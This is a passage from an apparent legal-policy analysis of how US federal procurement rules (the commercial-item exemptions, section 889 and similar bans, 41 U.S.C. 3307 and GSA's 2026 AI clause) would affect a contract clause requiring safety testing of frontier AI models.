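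The section 1821 lists do not seem to have appeared by the end of summer 2026, so the main ban on flow-down had probably not yet begun to apply. An April 2026 copy of the Department of War's *DFARS Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Class Deviations* showed no revision to the commercial rules. In June, Wiley Rein's *FY2026 NDAA Aims To Bolster Commercial Acquisition, Reduce Bid Protests* (2026) warned that sellers might not notice the act's benefits immediately because some provisions needed new rules first. The department revised its rules on negotiated contracts in July to carry out other parts of the act, according to Wiley Rein's tracker, *DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations*.

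Experience suggests this could take years. In 2018, Congress extended the defense lists to laws going back to October 1994, and the department opened a rulemaking case on commercial clauses. It published the final rule on November 15, 2024, in the Federal Register's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2024).

### One testing law in three wordings

An invented statute makes the effect of the lists easier to see. Suppose Congress passed this in 2027:

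> **Example testing statute.** An executive agency may buy access to a frontier model only if the seller shows that the developer has tested the model for capabilities that could help someone carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack.

The simplest version of the statute does not mention commercial purchases. In a second version, Congress adds a penalty: "A seller that knowingly submits a false test result is liable for a civil penalty of up to $1 million." In a third, Congress instead adds an override: "Notwithstanding section 1906 of title 41, this section applies to contracts for the procurement of commercial products and commercial services."

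| Wording | Commercial contracts | COTS items | Commercial subcontracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of commercial purchases | Exempt by default; the Council can decide otherwise | Exempt by default; the Administrator can decide otherwise | Exempt by default; the Council can decide otherwise |
| Civil penalty | Statute applies | Statute applies | No exemption |
| Override naming section 1906 | Statute applies | The Administrator can still exempt them | No exemption under section 1906 |

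With the plain wording, the statute would apply to a ChatGPT order until officials listed the statute. A trade association could petition for the listing on the first day. If the Council made no determination within 60 days, the Administrator would have to list the statute, and agencies could go back to buying untested models as commercial products. The statute would still cover frontier models bought under ordinary noncommercial contracts, but agencies rarely buy them that way.

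The civil penalty prevents both the Council and the Administrator from listing the statute as inapplicable to commercial purchases, even though Congress has written nothing about such purchases. But sections 1906 and 1907 refer to a "provision of law," and officials have often listed single sections or even parts of a sentence. The COTS entry on trafficking, for example, exempts sellers from one section of a longer law. If Congress put the testing duty in one section and the penalty in another, the Council could argue that only the section with the penalty was protected from listing, so it would be safer to put them together. The general penalties for making false claims to the government probably would not protect the testing statute, because the statute itself would not provide for them.

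The override is the clearest signal of what Congress wants, but this version does not name section 1907, so the Administrator could exempt every chatbot that counted as a COTS item. Congress could fix that by adding a reference to section 1907.

None of the three versions requires flow-down, so a developer that sells through others might not have the duty in its own contract. "No exemption" in the table means only that the lists would not prevent a flow-down requirement.

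The results change if Congress limits the statute to the Defense Department. A clause implementing the statute would then need a place on the section 1821 lists, and a civil penalty would not guarantee that place. Only a reference to section 3452 would guarantee a place on the lists for contracts and subcontracts, and it would not do so for the COTS list.

A government-wide statute should probably name section 3452 as well. Read literally, section 1824 stops the department from requiring a clause in a commercial subcontract unless the clause is on its lists or must be included. The lists are for defense-unique clauses, so an ordinary FAR clause on AI testing might not qualify. Congress may not have intended this result, but a drafter could avoid the argument by naming all three sections.

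### Clauses without a statute

These rules concern laws that Congress passes. If the FAR Council adopted the example testing clause as a matter of policy, section 1906 would not apply because there would be no new statute to list. The clause would still need a prescription that covered commercial purchases. Under the Department of War's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 1*, a DFARS clause applies to commercial products or services only if its prescription explicitly covers them.

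Clauses based only on regulation are also limited by customary commercial practice, meaning the terms that private buyers and sellers in the same market normally use.

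## Restrictions that Congress made reach commercial products

The default exemption for commercial purchases does not apply when Congress passes a restriction in the name of national security and procurement officials agree with it. Since 2017, Congress has banned Russian antivirus software, Chinese telecommunications equipment and several other products from federal purchasing. Officials have applied these bans to ordinary commercial purchases, including very small ones. Supporters of an AI safety clause could point to them as precedents, but the clause would require someone to judge how a company works rather than exclude a named company or component, as most of the bans do.

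### The two bans in section 889

Section 889 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019 covers telecommunications equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. It also covers video surveillance and telecommunications equipment from Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua when it serves a security purpose, such as guarding government buildings. The Secretary of Defense can add other companies with ties to the Chinese government. The FAR Council worried mainly about espionage, because Chinese law requires these companies to cooperate with the country's intelligence services.

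The section's product ban, in force since August 2019, prohibits agencies from buying equipment, systems or services that rely on the covered equipment for a substantial or essential component. Its use ban, in force since August 2020, prohibits them from signing, extending or renewing a contract with a company that uses such systems, whatever the company sells.

Suppose a company that runs its office network on Huawei routers offers an agency a word processor that contains no Chinese technology. The product ban does not affect the sale, but the use ban stops the agency from signing the contract.

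Section 889 does not mention commercial purchases, so by default they would have been exempt. The FAR Council made the written determination needed to cover them, and the Administrator for Federal Procurement Policy made one for COTS items. Both argued in the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2019) that a risky product is no less risky when the public can also buy it or when the purchase is small. They used the same reasoning a year later for the use ban.

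The wording of the law probably helped bring commercial purchases under the rule. The law begins "The head of an executive agency may not," as quoted by Inside Government Contracts, so it restricts the agency directly. The Council pointed out that agencies might break the law unknowingly if its rule left out commercial purchases. The example testing statute in the previous section has the same form, which would give officials a similar reason to apply it to commercial purchases, but they would still have to agree that testing mattered enough.

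The Council met Congress's one-year and two-year deadlines by issuing interim rules, which take effect before officials have dealt with public comments. It also told contracting officers to add the new clause to existing indefinite-delivery contracts, such as GSA Schedule contracts, before placing further orders under them. The bans could therefore take effect before those contracts expired.

### Why the use ban matters for AI safety

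A condition that a developer keep a safety framework would cover the company's general conduct, including its work for private customers. The use ban is a precedent because it applies even if a company never uses the Huawei equipment for federal work, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2020).

Other laws passed by Congress also make a company's eligibility for contracts depend on its general conduct. The Defense Department may not contract with companies whose lobbyists represent Chinese military companies, according to a memorandum from its office of Defense Pricing, Contracting, and Acquisition Policy. Companies must certify that they do not conduct restricted business in Sudan, and an agency can debar a company for up to three years for a false certification.

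The use ban has a serious weakness as a model for AI because it covers only the company that signs the contract. The FAR Council reasoned that an agency "enters into a contract" with the prime contractor alone, so the ban does not flow down to subcontractors. The Council considered extending it to the signer's parents, subsidiaries and affiliates in the United States, but did not do so in its 2020 rules.

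If Congress copied this structure and barred agencies from contracting with any company that develops frontier models without a safety framework, an agency could still buy an untested model from Carahsoft, a reseller that does not develop models. A developer might also sell through a subsidiary that had no models of its own.

The product ban would be a better template on this point because it covers the banned equipment throughout the supply chain and flows down to all subcontractors. Congress could bar agencies from buying any product or service that uses a frontier model whose developer has no safety framework. That wording would cover resellers, cloud providers and office software, and the sale would still depend on the developer's general conduct.

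Such a law would also need to define carefully what it means to keep a safety framework. Section 889 does not define "use," and the law firm Miller & Chevalier complained in *Latest Developments Under Section 889 Part B* that the 2020 rules left the word unclear. In June 2026, after contractors had faced almost six years of uncertainty, the FAR Council proposed some limits. *Proposed FAR Part 40 Rule* (Cassidy, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reports that commercial sales, warranty services and employees' personal equipment, for example, would not count as use.

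### What the FAR Council expected it to cost

The Council estimated that the use ban would cost companies at least $12 billion in the first year and at least $2.4 billion in each later year. About $11 billion of the first-year cost was for paperwork, because the July 2020 rule required a company to state with every offer whether it used covered equipment. The Council calculated that figure by multiplying 102,792 contractors by 378 awards each, three hours per statement and $94.76 per hour. It expected the government to spend another $11 billion reviewing the statements.

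The Council acknowledged that these figures are very rough. It assumed three hours for this statement, but had assumed about six minutes for the one required by the product ban. A company does need longer to check its whole business than to check one product, but it could presumably reuse much of that work in its next offer, so three hours may be too high. On the other hand, the Council left out the cost of replacing banned equipment because it had no data, and its estimate of paperwork in later years seems too low because it includes only new contractors' offers.

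In August 2020 the Council simplified the process with a follow-up rule, also titled *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2020). A company that reported once a year that it used no covered equipment could skip the statement on each offer. The Council estimated that this would save companies $1.6 billion in the first year, although the figures in its calculation give almost $1.9 billion.

The contractor also has to make only a "reasonable inquiry," which means looking at information it already has. It does not need to do an audit. Agency heads could grant one-time waivers from the use ban until August 2022.

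A safety-framework condition could cost far less, because only a few companies develop frontier models and each could make one statement a year. It would cost much more if the government instead asked all of its roughly 100,000 contractors about every AI model they used.

The Council also expected the use ban to raise prices and reduce competition, partly because some commercial companies would stop selling to the government. It accepted these effects for the sake of national security.

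### Bans on other suppliers and components

Congress had already banned the products of Kaspersky Lab, a Russian antivirus company, in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2018. Intelligence agencies suspected that the company's executives had close ties to the Russian government. The FAR Council put the ban into an interim rule in June 2018 and made the rule final without change in September 2019, according to the Federal Register (2019).

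The Kaspersky ban covers anything the company developed "in whole or in part," as well as products with components that use its software. This definition would suit AI well, because companies often build products on other companies' models.

The TikTok ban, passed in December 2022, covers the video app and any successor from its owner, ByteDance. It applies to government devices and to technology that contractors use for federal work, including employees' own phones.

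The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 also lets officials exclude suppliers without a new law each time. The Secretary of Homeland Security can issue exclusion orders for civilian agencies, and the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence can issue them for defense and intelligence systems. An order can exclude a named supplier or product, including a cloud service. If it affects a Schedule contract, GSA must remove the product from the Schedule, so no agency can order it there. Inside Government Contracts has reported the first order under the Act.

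An exclusion order could in principle keep an AI model out of most federal purchasing. But the Act defines supply chain risk as the risk that someone will sabotage a product, extract data from it or otherwise manipulate it in order to spy or disrupt. A developer's failure to run safety tests would not easily fit that definition alone.

The next ban starts on December 23, 2027, when agencies may no longer buy electronic products or services that include certain semiconductors from three Chinese manufacturers, SMIC, CXMT and YMTC. The Council published its proposed rule, *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026), in February 2026. It chose to cover COTS items and purchases under $15,000 for national security reasons, according to Inside Government Contracts' *FAR Council Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking to Implement Prohibition on Acquisition* (2026). Congress gave industry five years to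 prepare, far longer than under section 889. The ban does not affect products that agencies already own.

Only one of these laws is specifically about AI. Section 1532 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 bars defense contractors and subcontractors from using AI from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in their work for the Defense Department. The ban also covers AI from DeepSeek's owner, High Flyer, and from companies in which High Flyer has a stake of 20% or more, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *FY 2026 NDAA* (2026). It is narrower than the use ban in section 889, because a contractor may still use DeepSeek for its private customers. A clause applying the DeepSeek ban to commercial contracts would have to be on the section 1821 lists.

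| Restriction | What it excludes | Who decides what is covered |
|---|---|---|
| Section 889, product ban | Products that rely on covered Chinese telecommunications equipment | Congress named five companies; the Secretary of Defense can add others |
| Section 889, use ban | Companies that use such products | The same |
| Kaspersky ban | Anything Kaspersky developed, in whole or in part | Congress |
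| TikTok ban | TikTok and its successors | Congress |
| Exclusion orders | Named suppliers or products | Homeland Security, Defense or the Director of National Intelligence |
| Semiconductor ban | Electronics with certain chips from three Chinese companies | Congress named the companies; officials can add others |
| DeepSeek ban | AI from DeepSeek, High Flyer and related companies | Congress |

The FAR overhaul has gathered most of the government-wide bans now in force in Part 40. The government's *FAR Overhaul* page for that part prescribes a single clause for all solicitations and contracts, and the clause also appears in Part 12's table for commercial purchases.

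The bans also apply to micro-purchases. The *FAR Overhaul* page for Part 12 tells agencies to follow the security prohibitions in these purchases but not to use the clauses. Because the seller has not agreed to the clauses, the government employee making the purchase is responsible for avoiding banned products, even when ordering a $1 chatbot license.

Part of the example testing clause could work the same way. An agency could refuse to buy any model whose developer had not published test results. It could not enforce paragraph (c), the duty to report later incidents, this way, because the seller would have to agree to that duty in a contract.

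### Section 508 and accessibility

Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act also reaches commercial technology, but it sets a standard for products instead of excluding named suppliers. When an agency develops, buys, maintains or uses information technology, it must give people with disabilities access comparable to other people's. The U.S. Access Board, a federal agency, writes the technical standards. For example, a program must work with the software that reads the screen aloud to a blind employee.

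Section 508 places the duty on the agency, which must consider accessibility when it decides what to buy. Sellers usually supply a report, often on an industry template, that describes how well their product meets each standard. If the agency buys an inaccessible product, an employee or a member of the public can file a complaint against the agency, not the seller. Section 508 is not on the lists of inapplicable laws, and it does not depend on a clause in the seller's contract.

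The exceptions are broad:

- An agency does not have to meet a standard that would impose an undue burden on it or fundamentally alter the technology. If it relies on undue burden, it must still give people with disabilities the information in another way.
- If no product on the market meets all the standards, the agency may buy the one that best meets them.
- The law does not cover national security systems, which are government systems used for intelligence, military command, weapons and similar functions.
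- It does not cover technology that a contractor acquires incidentally while working on a federal contract.

Compliance has been poor. GSA's government-wide assessment for fiscal year 2023 found that fewer than 30% of the most-viewed web pages, documents and videos fully met the standards. Agencies produce much of that material themselves, so the figure is only indirect evidence about the software they buy. The Justice Department is supposed to report on compliance every two years, but it published no report between 2012 and 2023.

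A similar law for AI could require agencies to buy only models that met a published testing standard. It would apply to purchases through Carahsoft as well as from the developer, because the duty would fall on the agency. But if the law made an exception for the model that "best meets" the standard, agencies could go on buying frontier models even if no developer met it, and developers would have little reason to change.

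Accessibility is also easier to check than AI safety. An agency can try a program with a screen reader before buying it. It can run some safety tests on a model too, but it cannot tell from using the model whether the developer follows its own safety framework.

### How well the analogy holds

Each ban rests on an act of Congress, and the main justification for most is national security. The bans stop the agency from buying something, so they do not depend entirely on a seller's promise. In nearly every case, a contracting officer can rely on a list of names and a yes-or-no answer from the seller.

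Some safety conditions would fit this pattern. A company can easily state whether it has published a safety framework, and anyone can check. But a bad framework would satisfy that condition as well as a good one. A duty to test for dangerous capabilities is harder to verify, because someone must decide which tests are adequate and whether the developer tried hard enough to find problems. Contracting officers are not trained to make those judgments.

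Officials already treat process requirements more leniently than exclusions, even within Part 40. The ban on Kaspersky software applies to every purchase. The requirement that contractors take basic measures to protect government information on their systems applies to most commercial purchases but exempts COTS items. Cassidy and colleagues note that in June 2026 the Council proposed the same exemption for its new rules on controlled unclassified information (information that is sensitive but not classified).

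That exemption makes sense when the seller receives no sensitive information, as with a keyboard or printer paper, but less so for a chatbot, because employees may type government information into it. Supporters of a safety clause could fairly argue that officials should not automatically extend the exemption to frontier models. Opponents will probably reply that process requirements belong in custom contracts.

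In the 2026 defense act, Congress banned DeepSeek by name but did not set detailed safety requirements for American models. According to King & Spalding, it told the Defense Department to develop a security framework for AI with industry and universities. It also told the department to set up a team to assess models, including commercial ones, and both provisions leave the difficult judgments to officials.

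A safety condition could work more like a ban if an expert body assessed each developer's testing and published a list of models that passed. Contracting officers would only need to check the list, much as they now check for excluded suppliers. FedRAMP already works roughly like this for cloud services. The government would need enough skilled staff to assess new models quickly, or agencies would have to wait to buy them.

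Frontier models also have fewer substitutes than Kaspersky's software did. Agencies could switch to another company's antivirus program, and the ban did not take away a product that most of them considered essential. Only a few companies make frontier models, and HHS has already argued that no other product can replace Claude. If a rule excluded one of these companies, officials would face strong pressure to make an exception.

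Section 889 and a safety condition on AI models also differ in who bears the risk. The FAR Council applied section 889 to commercial products mainly because banned equipment could expose the government and its contractors to spying. If an agency buys a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, its purchase hardly changes the danger, since the public can use the same model. A safety condition on the purchase would mainly serve to influence how the developer treats all its customers. Congress can choose to use federal purchasing that way, but if it left the decision to officials, they could more easily justify requiring tests that protect the agency itself, such as tests for data leaks or for actions that users did not authorize.

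## The limit on adding government clauses to commercial contracts

Officials could write an AI safety clause without waiting for Congress. The lists of inapplicable laws would not affect it, but 41 U.S.C. 3307, which also comes from the 1994 Act, would. Under that section, a commercial contract should contain, "to the maximum extent practicable", only clauses that carry out a law or executive order applicable to commercial purchases or that are consistent with customary commercial practice. The statute also requires officials to list suitable clauses in the FAR, so contracting officers seldom have to apply the test themselves.

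A testing clause based only on policy would not carry out any law or order. A president could fix that with an executive order, though the power to issue one has legal limits. Without an order, the clause's supporters would have to show that it fits how private customers buy frontier models, or find another way to make testing part of the purchase.

### The old rule and the new one

In the FAR's old Part 12, section 12.301 set out the statutory test and section 12.302 covered how a contracting officer could depart from the standard terms. A marked-up comparison from the law firm Crowell & Moring shows that the overhaul merged the two into a new section, 12.205.

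| | Old 12.301 and 12.302 | Overhauled 12.205 |
|---|---|---|
| The statutory test | Written out in full | Not repeated, though Part 12 still cites the statute |
| Adding another FAR clause | Allowed by addendum if consistent with customary practice | Allowed for five subjects, such as options and construction; otherwise needs a deviation |
| Adding a term that conflicts with customary practice | Needs a waiver, with evidence about the market | Needs a deviation |
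| Dropping a clause that conflicts with customary practice | No general procedure | Allowed with approval, unless the clause carries out a statute or executive order |
| Adding an agency's own clause | Needs an agency-specific statute or a senior official's approval | Allowed if the agency's supplement directs it |

Under the old rule, a request to depart from customary practice had to describe that practice, justify the unusual term and explain why the customary one would not meet the government's needs. Section 12.205 requires none of this before an agency issues a deviation. Individual contracting officers now have less freedom to add a safety clause, but an agency whose leaders want one can add it with less justification.

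Contracting officers can still adjust the main commercial clause, 52.212-4, which covers matters such as payment, warranties and termination. They may tailor it "to reflect customary commercial practice," except for the paragraphs that carry out statutes. If safety testing became a customary term in AI contracts, tailoring the clause would be the simplest way to add it.

### What is in the tables

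Section 12.205 has one table of contract clauses and another of solicitation provisions, which apply only before award and mostly ask bidders to certify something. Each entry has a stated source. The counts from the *FAR Overhaul* page for Part 12 are:

| Source | Contract clauses | Solicitation provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 67 | 18 |
| Executive order | 7 | 1 |
| Other | 7 | 2 |
| Total | 81 | 21 |

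The 81 entries cover only 63 different clauses because some are alternate versions. A contracting officer includes only the clauses whose prescriptions fit the purchase, so an order for a chatbot would not include the clauses on aerosols or cargo ships.

The clauses marked "Other" are mostly administrative and cover subjects such as identity checks for contractor staff, security requirements and work in dangerous places overseas. None of them regulates how a company treats its private customers, whereas a general duty to test frontier models would.

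The clauses based on executive orders are better precedents. They cover convict labor, child labor, notices of union rights, employees' eligibility to work, paid sick leave, diversity programs and texting while driving. Presidents have evidently been willing to use ordinary commercial contracts to influence how companies behave, even on subjects that have little to do with the product. A testing clause based on an executive order would not be unusual among these clauses.

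It might not stay there long, however. The FAR Council and OMB plan to recommend that the White House rescind earlier orders that conflict with the overhaul's goals. A later president could also revoke the order behind the safety clause.

### Waivers and additions

If the Council added the testing clause to the table as a matter of policy, its source would be "Other," and agencies could waive it. The contracting officer would first have to find the clause inconsistent with customary commercial practice. The head of the contracting activity, who runs an agency's buying office, could then approve a waiver for one purchase. The agency's senior procurement executive could approve one for a class of purchases, such as all AI subscriptions.

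So one agency after another could use this procedure to drop a government-wide clause without any change to the FAR, unless the clause carried out a statute or an executive order.

Contracting officers may include a clause from outside the tables and the five optional subjects only if the agency issues a deviation or its supplement directs them to use the clause in commercial purchases.

The Department of Transportation (2026) relied on this exception in August. It changed its supplement to prescribe a new clause that gathers its approved clauses for commercial contracts, so contracting officers can insert them where they fit. The department made the change by class deviation and plans to seek public comment after the FAR rules are final.

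Another agency could add an AI testing clause in the same way, and its contracting officers would then use it without asking for permission each time. But the exception removes only the need for a deviation. A seller could still argue that the clause violated section 3307 because it neither carried out a law or order nor matched commercial practice.

The Department of War already uses its supplement heavily. Its *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 12* adds 15 solicitation provisions to commercial purchases, in addition to its own contract clauses. Thirteen cite statutes, and the other two concern cybersecurity assessments and the department's risk scores for suppliers.

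### What the September proposal would change

The proposed rule of September 18, 2026 would make much of this arrangement permanent regulation. Ross Nodurft, head of the trade group Alliance for Digital Innovation, summarized the changes in FedScoop's *The government is asking industry to help rewrite how it buys technology* (2026). The old system gave contracting officers long checklists of clauses. Under the proposal, each clause would state whether it applies to commercial purchases, and agencies would need a deviation to add more clauses.

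Nodurft supports most of the proposal but wants limits on agencies' new flexibility to tailor commercial clauses, because a company could otherwise face two sets of rules for the same product. For example, one agency could easily change a safety-testing clause to require more detailed results, while another accepted the results the developer had already published.

### The developer's license

Software companies normally sell under their own standard licenses. Under Section 12.107, agencies are to accept the license offered to the public if it is consistent with federal law and meets the government's needs. The seller attaches the license to the contract as an addendum, and the government should have only the software rights the license grants. The overhaul kept these rules almost word for word.

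The license may contain the developer's own safety rules, such as a ban on using the model to design weapons. Those rules restrict how the agency uses the model but do not require the developer to test it.

Section 12.107 also creates a problem for paragraph (b) of the example testing clause, which requires a written summary of test methods and results. Agencies generally must not require a seller to provide technical information about commercial software that the seller does not customarily give the public. An agency can ask for the test results a developer publishes with each new model, but a developer that keeps its methods secret could object that paragraph (b) requires more than the section allows.

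Chatbots do not fit the rule perfectly, because the agency usually gets access to a model on someone else's computers rather than a copy of the software. A lawyer for the agency could argue that this is a service, so the limit on technical information does not apply. But the old *Part 12* treated services delivered over the internet much like software when it discussed supplier licenses.

Federal law overrides some license terms. The best-known example is an indemnity, a promise by the customer to cover the supplier's losses if someone sues. An open-ended indemnity could violate the Anti-Deficiency Act, which forbids officials to commit money that Congress has not provided. The government's standard clause for commercial contracts makes such an indemnity unenforceable against the government, even if an employee clicks "I agree."

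Automatic renewals raise the same problem when they commit future funds. A license also cannot replace the federal process for contract disputes with private arbitration or a state court lawsuit. A 2018 GSA rule added protection against suppliers that unilaterally change important license terms after the sale. These rules protect the government's money and legal position, but none gives it a right to safety testing.

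### Small purchases without written clauses

Section 12.401 does not require any written clauses for a micro-purchase, which is generally a purchase of $15,000 or less. Employees often make these purchases with a government charge card, and many are not contracting officers. Negotiating terms could easily cost more than the purchase is worth. The FAR similarly states that checking whether a price is reasonable may cost more than the check would save.

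At ChatGPT Enterprise's old Schedule price of $191 per user per year, $15,000 would cover 78 employees. An office that bought a similar service directly from a developer at that price could give all of them access to a frontier model without any written government clauses. The FAR forbids agencies from splitting a larger purchase just to use a simpler procedure, but a small office might need only 78 accounts.

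The protection against unauthorized obligations, including indemnities, applies automatically to micro-purchases. Officials could amend the FAR to make a short safety term apply automatically too, although a seller that never saw the term would have good reason to complain. Section 12.401 also does not stop a buyer from adding a clause voluntarily. An agency could tell its cardholders to buy only from developers that had accepted certain terms in advance.

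### How sellers enforce the limit

A company that objects to a clause can file a protest with the Court of Federal Claims or with GAO, Congress's audit office. It normally must file before bids are due. The leading court case is *CGI Federal Inc. v. United States*, which the Federal Circuit decided in 2015.

The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) sought to hire contractors through the GSA Schedule to find mistaken Medicare payments. The contractors would earn a share of the money they recovered, but under new payment terms they could not bill for a disputed claim until it had passed the second of five levels of appeal. CGI, which already did this kind of work, protested to GAO that no ordinary commercial customer would make it wait so long. It lost and went to the Court of Federal Claims without having submitted a bid.

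The Court of Federal Claims ruled for the government because it thought Part 12 did not govern Schedule orders. The Federal Circuit reversed, holding that CGI could sue even though it had not bid, because it had objected in time and kept pursuing its case. The court also held that the limit on unusual terms applied to Schedule orders and that CMS had violated that limit.

GAO has reached similar results. In *Smelkinson Sysco Food Services* (1999), it upheld a protest against a clause in a military food contract that restricted what the distributor could charge for goods from its own affiliates. In *Red River Waste Solutions* (2016), the Army wanted companies to price trash collection at Fort Polk by the ton. GAO upheld a protest because the Army had not shown that pricing by the ton was customary and did not have a waiver.

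All three disputes were about money, not public safety. But the old rule covered "any additional terms or conditions," with no exception for important subjects, so the agency's good motives would not have been enough to justify a testing clause, even if a judge had more sympathy for it than for slow payment.

*CGI Federal* matters for AI because agencies buy many chatbots through the Schedule. If an HHS contracting officer had added the example testing clause to an order for Claude under the old rule, the clause would have been open to the same objection as the Medicare terms.

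The overhaul has made it less certain whether the ban on extra clauses covers Schedule orders. Under section 12.200, agencies are to buy from existing government-wide contracts, including the Schedule, when they can, and to use the procedures in Subpart 12.2 when they cannot. The ban is in section 12.205, which is part of that subpart, so an agency could argue that it no longer covers Schedule orders. The argument is not very strong, because section 3307 still applies and Part 12 takes precedence over inconsistent parts of the FAR.

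GSA also proposed on September 22 to move the ordering procedures for the Schedule into its own supplement, according to *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*. If GSA wants agencies to add safety terms to orders, it could say so clearly in that rule.

Only an actual or prospective bidder with a direct economic interest can protest. Carahsoft could challenge a testing clause in an order it hoped to win, but a developer that sells only through resellers probably could not. Safety advocates cannot protest an agency's decision to leave the clause out.

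Some sellers will decide not to fight a large customer over one clause. Under *Blue & Gold Fleet*, a 2007 Federal Circuit decision, a company that bids without objecting to an obvious problem usually can't challenge it later. Even when a protest succeeds, the agency can often keep the term by getting the approval it should have had. An agency with strong reasons for a safety clause might therefore still get it after a delay of a few months.

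### Is safety testing customary?

Contracting officers find out what is customary through market research. They can read sellers' standard contracts, ask companies what terms they accept from private customers, and talk to large private buyers. The Department of War requires its staff to at least contact knowledgeable people in government and industry about what the market offers and what it costs. Other federal contracts are poor evidence because the research is meant to find out which terms are customary when the government is not the customer.

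There is plenty of evidence that safety work is normal in the AI industry. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have published safety frameworks, and leading developers commonly release some test results with major new models. Several let outside groups test models before release. A 2025 California law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish frameworks and report certain serious incidents to the state.

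It is harder to show that testing is normal in *contracts*. Developers mostly test because of their own policies, public commitments or legal duties, not because a bank or hospital has made them promise to. A developer can usually change its framework without asking its customers. The government would be asking for more if it wanted an enforceable promise.

On this evidence, different parts of the example testing clause would do differently:

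- A request for the developer's published framework and test results is probably consistent with customary practice, because it asks for nothing that other customers cannot get.
- A duty to test for dangerous capabilities is harder to defend. Frontier developers already do much of this work, but they choose the tests and decide what counts as a pass.
- A duty to report incidents within 72 hours has a partial precedent. Business customers often negotiate for notice if someone steals their data. They do not normally expect a report when a stranger misuses the same model.
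- Access for government testers before release would be difficult to justify as an ordinary term of sale, even though some developers allow it voluntarily.

The statute requires a clause to be "consistent" with customary practice, which leaves some room for disagreement. An agency could argue that a promise to follow a published framework meets this test, since the developer already claims to follow it. A seller would answer that private customers do not get this promise, so the government is adding a real legal risk. The seller seems to have the better argument for now, but the agency's case would improve quickly if insurers, banks and other large customers began to demand safety commitments.

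There are only five or six leading developers, so the contracting officer could survey all of them in a week or two. But with so few, a single developer without a safety framework could reasonably argue that the others' practices were not the custom of the whole industry.

### Clauses, requirements and evaluation factors

Instead of adding a clause, an agency can write a condition as a technical requirement, which describes what it wants to buy, or as an evaluation factor, which it uses to compare offers. The limit on extra clauses restricts these much less, because an agency has to be able to say what it needs.

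Under the old *Part 12*, agencies had to describe a product's function, performance or essential physical characteristics, and how they would use it. An agency that plans to let a model read private medical records can ask for one that does not leak them, without proving that other customers have asked for the same thing. The requirement must reflect a real need and should not restrict competition more than necessary.

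This limit makes it harder for an agency to require tests that mainly protect people outside the agency. A biodefense laboratory could plausibly connect its own work to a test of whether an AI system helps users make biological weapons, but an office buying AI to help write press releases could not easily do so.

Here is one way to rewrite the example as a technical requirement:

> **Example requirement.** The model shall resist attempts to make it disclose stored records or take actions that the user has not authorized. The offeror shall demonstrate this with test results for the version offered.

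The wording is narrower than the original clause, but it would be easier to defend. It also solves part of the reseller problem, because Carahsoft would need evidence about the model to meet the requirement and would have to get it from the developer even without a flow-down clause.

Agencies cannot avoid the limit just by moving a contract term into the technical section. In *CGI Federal*, CMS could not have kept its payment schedule by calling it a performance requirement. A duty to report incidents for two years would raise similar doubts, because it is a promise about the developer's later conduct rather than a feature of the model.

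Under section 12.105 of the overhauled quality rules, agencies are to rely on the contractor for the testing needed to show that a commercial service meets the contract. The old rules expressly allowed different inspection procedures for complex products or critical uses, but the overhauled Part 12 omits that passage. An agency that wants to run its own tests should therefore announce them before bids are due. Otherwise, it may have little choice but to trust the developer's results.

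An evaluation factor is softer. The FAR says that most commercial purchases need no more than technical quality, price and past performance, but it lets agencies tailor the factors to the purchase. For example, the Department of War must consider supply chain risk when it buys information technology for national security systems. A civilian agency could give credit for safety testing:

> **Example evaluation factor.** The agency will rate an offer more highly if the offeror provides results from the developer's tests of whether the model could help someone carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack.

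This factor does not force a developer to release secret information, so it largely avoids the conflict with section 12.107. A losing bidder could still protest that the factor had no reasonable connection to the agency's needs. A larger drawback is that a model with no testing might still win on price. The winner's statements about future testing would bind it only if the agency wrote them into the contract.

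| Form of the testing condition | What an agency or the Council would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| FAR clause based on policy | The Council adds it to the tables as "Other" | Agencies can waive it if it conflicts with customary practice |
| FAR clause based on an executive order | The Council adds it and names the order as its source | A later president can revoke the order |
| Clause in an agency supplement | The agency directs its contracting officers to use it | It covers one agency, and sellers can protest it |
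| Clause in a single contract | The agency approves an individual deviation | It covers one purchase, and sellers can protest it |
| Technical requirement | The agency includes it in the description of what it needs | It must relate to the agency's own use of the model |
| Evaluation factor | The agency announces it in the solicitation | An untested model can still win |

An evaluation factor also works only when developers compete. If an agency asks for Claude by name, several resellers may compete on price, but they all offer the same model with the same test results. HHS could therefore use a factor in its planned competition among several suppliers, but not in its short-term award to Anthropic. For purchases of up to $9 million, the FAR's simplified procedures give the contracting officer broad discretion over how to compare quotations and don't require a formal scoring plan. HHS could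 require every supplier to protect against data leaks, then give extra credit to developers that had tested their models for more dangerous capabilities.

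## The General Services Administration's AI clause as a test case

In 2026 GSA wrote its own clause for the AI models it buys, without waiting for Congress or the FAR Council. The clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, has been in force since October 19. It applies to commercial purchases and overrides conflicting terms in the seller's license. GSA wrote it mainly to protect government data, but a few of its terms concern safety. Its history gives some idea of how sellers would respond to an AI safety clause.

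### The March draft

GSA published the first draft of the clause on March 6, 2026, and planned to include it in Refresh 31, the next update of its Schedule contracts. A law firm's alert, Burr's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026), notes that the draft followed the government's public break with Anthropic.

Two of the draft's terms bear on that dispute. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given the government a license to use the AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing requests because of the developer's "discretionary policies." The developer would not have had to retrain its model, but it might have had to turn off filters that made the model decline certain requests. A rule against helping with weapons design is discretionary if no law requires it, so the second term could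 have weakened safety rules that developers had adopted voluntarily.

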